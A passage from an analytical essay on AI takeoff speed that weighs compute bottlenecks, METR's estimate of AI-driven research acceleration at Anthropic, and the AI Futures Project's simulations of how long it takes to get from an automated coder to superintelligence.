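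Progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. That condition doesn't depend on the stock of chips, so a richer world would have a faster software explosion but would be no more likely to have one. Growth of 3% a year would make the economy about 2.6 times as large in 2060 as in 2028. If the stock of chips grew by the same factor and λ is 0.5, the explosion would be 38% shorter, the same reduction as in Erdil's equation because the exponent is the same. If chips also improved 32% a year over those 32 years, progress would start more than 100 times as fast, though that is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula.

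The main objection is that, past some point, AI researchers might be unable to speed up progress any further without more chips to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety, has suggested a milder version of this bottleneck, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

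software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, a thousand times as much labour makes progress 45 times faster. The lack of extra chips greatly reduces the benefit of extra labour, but it doesn't cap the speed of progress. There would be a cap under a formula in which labour and compute are poorer substitutes.

The size of the economy matters more if compute is a bottleneck. Once AI does all the research, labour also depends on chips, so doubling the stock of chips doubles both labour and the compute for experiments, and so doubles the rate of progress. Doubling software efficiency alone raises the rate by only 46%. A larger stock would help less if useful experiments had to be nearly as big as the best models, because those models would probably be bigger too.

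All of this concerns chips that already exist when AGI arrives. After a sudden rise in spending, the number of chips in use might grow by only about a tenth in the first year. If a software explosion takes less than a year, it will be over before the world economy can contribute much more.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimates that the pace of development on well-defined tasks doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

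On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the data no longer fit this explanation when unreleased internal models are included. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

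In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with unchanged compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice what METR found. Either the staff overestimate how much the model helps them or bottlenecks slow progress more than the formula assumes.

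METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is very tentative, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the compute used for research. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and counting this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

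For example, suppose labour and research compute were each twice what earlier trends would have provided. Progress would double, and labour would account for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. AI's share would be below 55% if Anthropic had also hired more people than usual. Research compute costs money, so if Tadepalli is right, budgets still have a large effect on the pace of AI research even while AI does more of the work.

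The acceleration may also have other causes. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, so a new method can speed up progress without AI doing the research. METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

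Outsiders can't resolve these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

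World output would then be only about 3% larger than it is today. In Erdil's equation, if AGI arrives in 2028 and 1.4% of world output is devoted to it, takeoff lasts almost five years. The end point of that takeoff is different from superintelligence, but superintelligence by late 2027 would be strong evidence that takeoff speed depends much more on AI research than on the wider economy's resources.

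### Simulated dates and takeoff speeds

The AI Futures Project's model covers both the arrival date and the takeoff, so it can show how the two are related. It follows a leading AI company as it develops an automated coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, and finally superintelligence. The superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best researcher at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The modellers define superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, on almost every cognitive task, is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional.

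World output doesn't appear in the model. The modellers enter yearly forecasts of the company's compute and human workforce, with growth in both slowing over time. For the December 2025 version, they lowered both forecasts, which delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Adding compute for experiments as a separate input delayed it by about another year.

The length of takeoff depends heavily on a ratio called b (unrelated to Erdil's b). This is the time it takes AI's contribution to research to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took, assuming that only research taste improves. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last.

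| b | Time for ten doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 years |
| 1.0 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 8.7 years |

The median value of b is 1.2, so in the typical simulation research taste can't keep progress accelerating unless the company also gets more compute. But b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. A larger stock of chips could shorten the first doubling, and therefore the later ones. Lowering b from 1.2 to 0.7 cuts the total time by a factor of eight, which would be hard to match by enlarging the economy.

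In these simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when arrival is earlier. Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below 0.7, about twice the proportion in the full set. One reason is that some inputs make automation more useful both before and after that milestone. The modellers also assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably does so at research taste too. The correlation therefore partly reflects a choice of inputs, as it does in Davidson's model.

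Simulations in which AGI arrives late also have more compute by the time AI takes over the research, yet their takeoffs still tend to be slower because the difficulty of improving AI outweighs the extra compute. Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, isn't sure this is correct. If AGI arrives late, a vast amount of compute will be available, and the first methods to work may use it very inefficiently, so AI could make large gains quickly by fixing the inefficiency. This is close to Shulman and Sandberg's argument, and whether it holds depends on what caused the delay. If AGI was late because research is hard, AI researchers may struggle as well. But a single missing idea could delay AGI for decades and still leave many easy improvements for AI to find.

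The model also leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them or does other work in the economy, so Lifland adjusted its results to allow for this. The model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, which he raised to 30%. He raised the chance of getting there in under three years much more, from 43% to 60%. The wider economy has little time to contribute to a takeoff that takes a few months, but if software research stalls, more chips and a larger economy could still bring superintelligence within a few years.
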